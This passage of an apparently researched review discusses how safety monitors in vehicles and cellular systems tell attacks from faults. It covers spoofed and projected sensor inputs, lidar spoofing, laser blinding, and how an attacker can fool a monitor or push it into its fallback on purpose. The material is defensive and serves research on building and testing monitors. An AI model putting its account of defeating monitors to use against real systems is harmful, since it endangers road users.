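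When the condition fails, the attacker can create two situations, one safe and one dangerous, that produce identical measurements. More computing power or training data can't separate them. Noise doesn't remove this limit, and it weakens the guarantee that applies when the condition holds, because random errors can make the monitor reject the true explanation.

Designers can still choose how the monitor responds when several explanations are possible. In one simulated attack, a monitor that accepted the explanation the attacker wanted never switched to the fallback, and the load deviation reached 53 times the safe limit. A monitor that checked every possible explanation, and switched if any was dangerous, kept the deviation below 60% of the limit. But an attacker can exploit this caution to force the fallback whenever they like, by pushing the system towards the switching point.

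Two changes made the monitor harder to defeat:

- **Trusted measurements.** Adding enough measurements that phones can't falsify raised the number of false ones the monitor could tolerate from two to six, which was every phone-based measurement in the model. This required three trusted counters inside the base stations, and their placement mattered.
- **A narrower question.** The monitor needs to know whether the system is safe and doesn't have to reconstruct everything about it. When the safety rule concerned only the total load, the monitor could tolerate three false measurements instead of one.

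For a car, the equivalent might be a wheel-speed sensor on protected wiring and a monitor that checks only whether the gap ahead is large enough. The exact numbers don't carry over, because the model has a handful of simple measurements linked by linear equations, and neither is true of a camera image of a road. Even in the model, an error of less than 1% in the equations could change the calculated tolerance by a factor of three.

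The impossibility result is easier to apply to cars. If a projected sign and a real sign produce the same readings on every sensor a car has, no monitor on that car can tell them apart. Authentication wouldn't help, because the camera accurately recorded what was in front of it. Al-Eryani makes a similar point about phones, which can accurately report poor conditions that their owner created on purpose.

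### Attacks and faults missing from the data

A classifier such as AD2, which has no "unknown" label, cannot label a new attack correctly. Zhang, Luo and colleagues list 12 kinds of attack that earlier research had largely overlooked, including the three they demonstrated. Several are combinations or sequences of known attacks, so even a complete list of individual attacks would not cover them.

An "unknown" result is useful but ambiguous, because it may come from a new attack, an unusual fault or a type of snow that wasn't in the training data. If the car treated every unknown as hostile, rare weather would trigger its security response, so the general fallback is the better first choice.

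Researchers could test whether a monitor recognises an unfamiliar type of attack by leaving each attack class out of the training data in turn and testing the monitor on it. The main measures would be how often the monitor labelled the attack "unknown", how often it chose a wrong class, and how much harm the response to that wrong class would do. The same test with faults would show whether the monitor misclassifies new faults as attacks.

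The main obstacle is that recordings of attacks usually come from one team's simulator or test vehicle and contain few faults. Possenti and colleagues found that public driving datasets cover bad weather fairly well but contain few examples of hardware, calibration or software faults. Their software helps fill this gap by altering camera, lidar and radar recordings in 94 ways, at up to four levels of severity. It labels each altered frame with the fault, its category and the affected part of the sensor.

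The same recordings could serve as a shared test for attacks and faults if researchers added attacks to the drives and labelled them in the same way. The most useful result would be a confusion matrix, which would show, for example, how often the monitor classified lidar spoofing as interference from another car.

Such a test would have three limits. The fault software alters recordings, so the test can't show how a wrong response would change the rest of the drive. Possenti and colleagues haven't yet matched the software's severity levels to measurements from damaged sensors. The software also adds at most one labelled fault to a frame, whereas a real attacker might attack when the lens is already dirty. A monitor that did well on this data would still need testing on real faults.

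### Acting before the cause is known

Independent sensors are the most direct way to get more evidence. If a laser blinds the camera, radar can still measure the distance to the car ahead. In the base-rate example, a second sensor can supply the evidence that turns a weak suspicion into a strong one. But separate sensors may share a weakness. DejaVu affects the pairing of camera and lidar data because both depend on the same network and clocks. Fog can also degrade both sensors, and Possenti and colleagues note that a calibration fault can leave each sensor looking healthy even though their measurements no longer line up. The sensors therefore also need separate power, wiring and clocks, and must not all be vulnerable to the same weather.

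Active checks use a signal that the attacker can't easily predict. Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe lidar that varies the timing of its pulses or gives them a recognisable pattern, and radar that varies its frequencies at random. A real echo follows these changes, but a false signal prepared in advance does not. Pulses from another car's lidar would also fail, so the check can't distinguish spoofing from accidental interference. This hardly matters for the immediate response, because the car should reject a false echo in both cases.

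These checks have limits. Attackers have already found ways to interfere with some newer lidar designs. A specially shaped object would pass the checks because it returns genuine echoes. Ordinary cameras, the sensors that read signs and traffic lights, can't use the method because they emit nothing.

If the car waits before classifying a disturbance, it can gather more evidence about how the disturbance behaves. A crack in the lens stays in the same part of the image as the car moves, while a patch on a sign moves with the sign. Glare usually fades when the car turns, but an aimed laser may follow the car. Possenti and colleagues recommend matching the observation time to whether a fault is permanent, intermittent or brief, so no fixed delay will suit every case. The car must also drive safely while it waits.

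A self-driving vehicle can respond to a perception error before it knows the cause. To test which errors matter most, Nascimento and colleagues altered the information that a simulated car's perception system passed to its controls. They ran 18,356 simulations at a junction without traffic lights, 9,661 of them with an added error. Missed objects, blind areas, phantom objects, delayed information and angular drift in objects' positions each significantly increased the odds of a collision. Linear drift reduced the distance to other vehicles but did not significantly increase those odds. The simulations covered only one kind of junction, so the errors that matter most could differ on a motorway.

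Slowing down and leaving a larger gap would help with most of these errors, whether an attacker, a fault or fog caused them, so the car can do both without knowing how likely an attack is. Shahriar and colleagues recommend these measures when confidence in the fused sensor data is low.

A cautious response can still cause harm, and an attacker can try to trigger it repeatedly. Triggering the fallback on a busy road could cause a traffic jam, or a rear-end collision if the fallback is a sudden stop. A gradual slowdown limits the harm from each false alarm, but it doesn't stop the attacker from causing another. If the disturbance keeps returning at the same place, the car or its manufacturer needs to determine whether someone is causing it.
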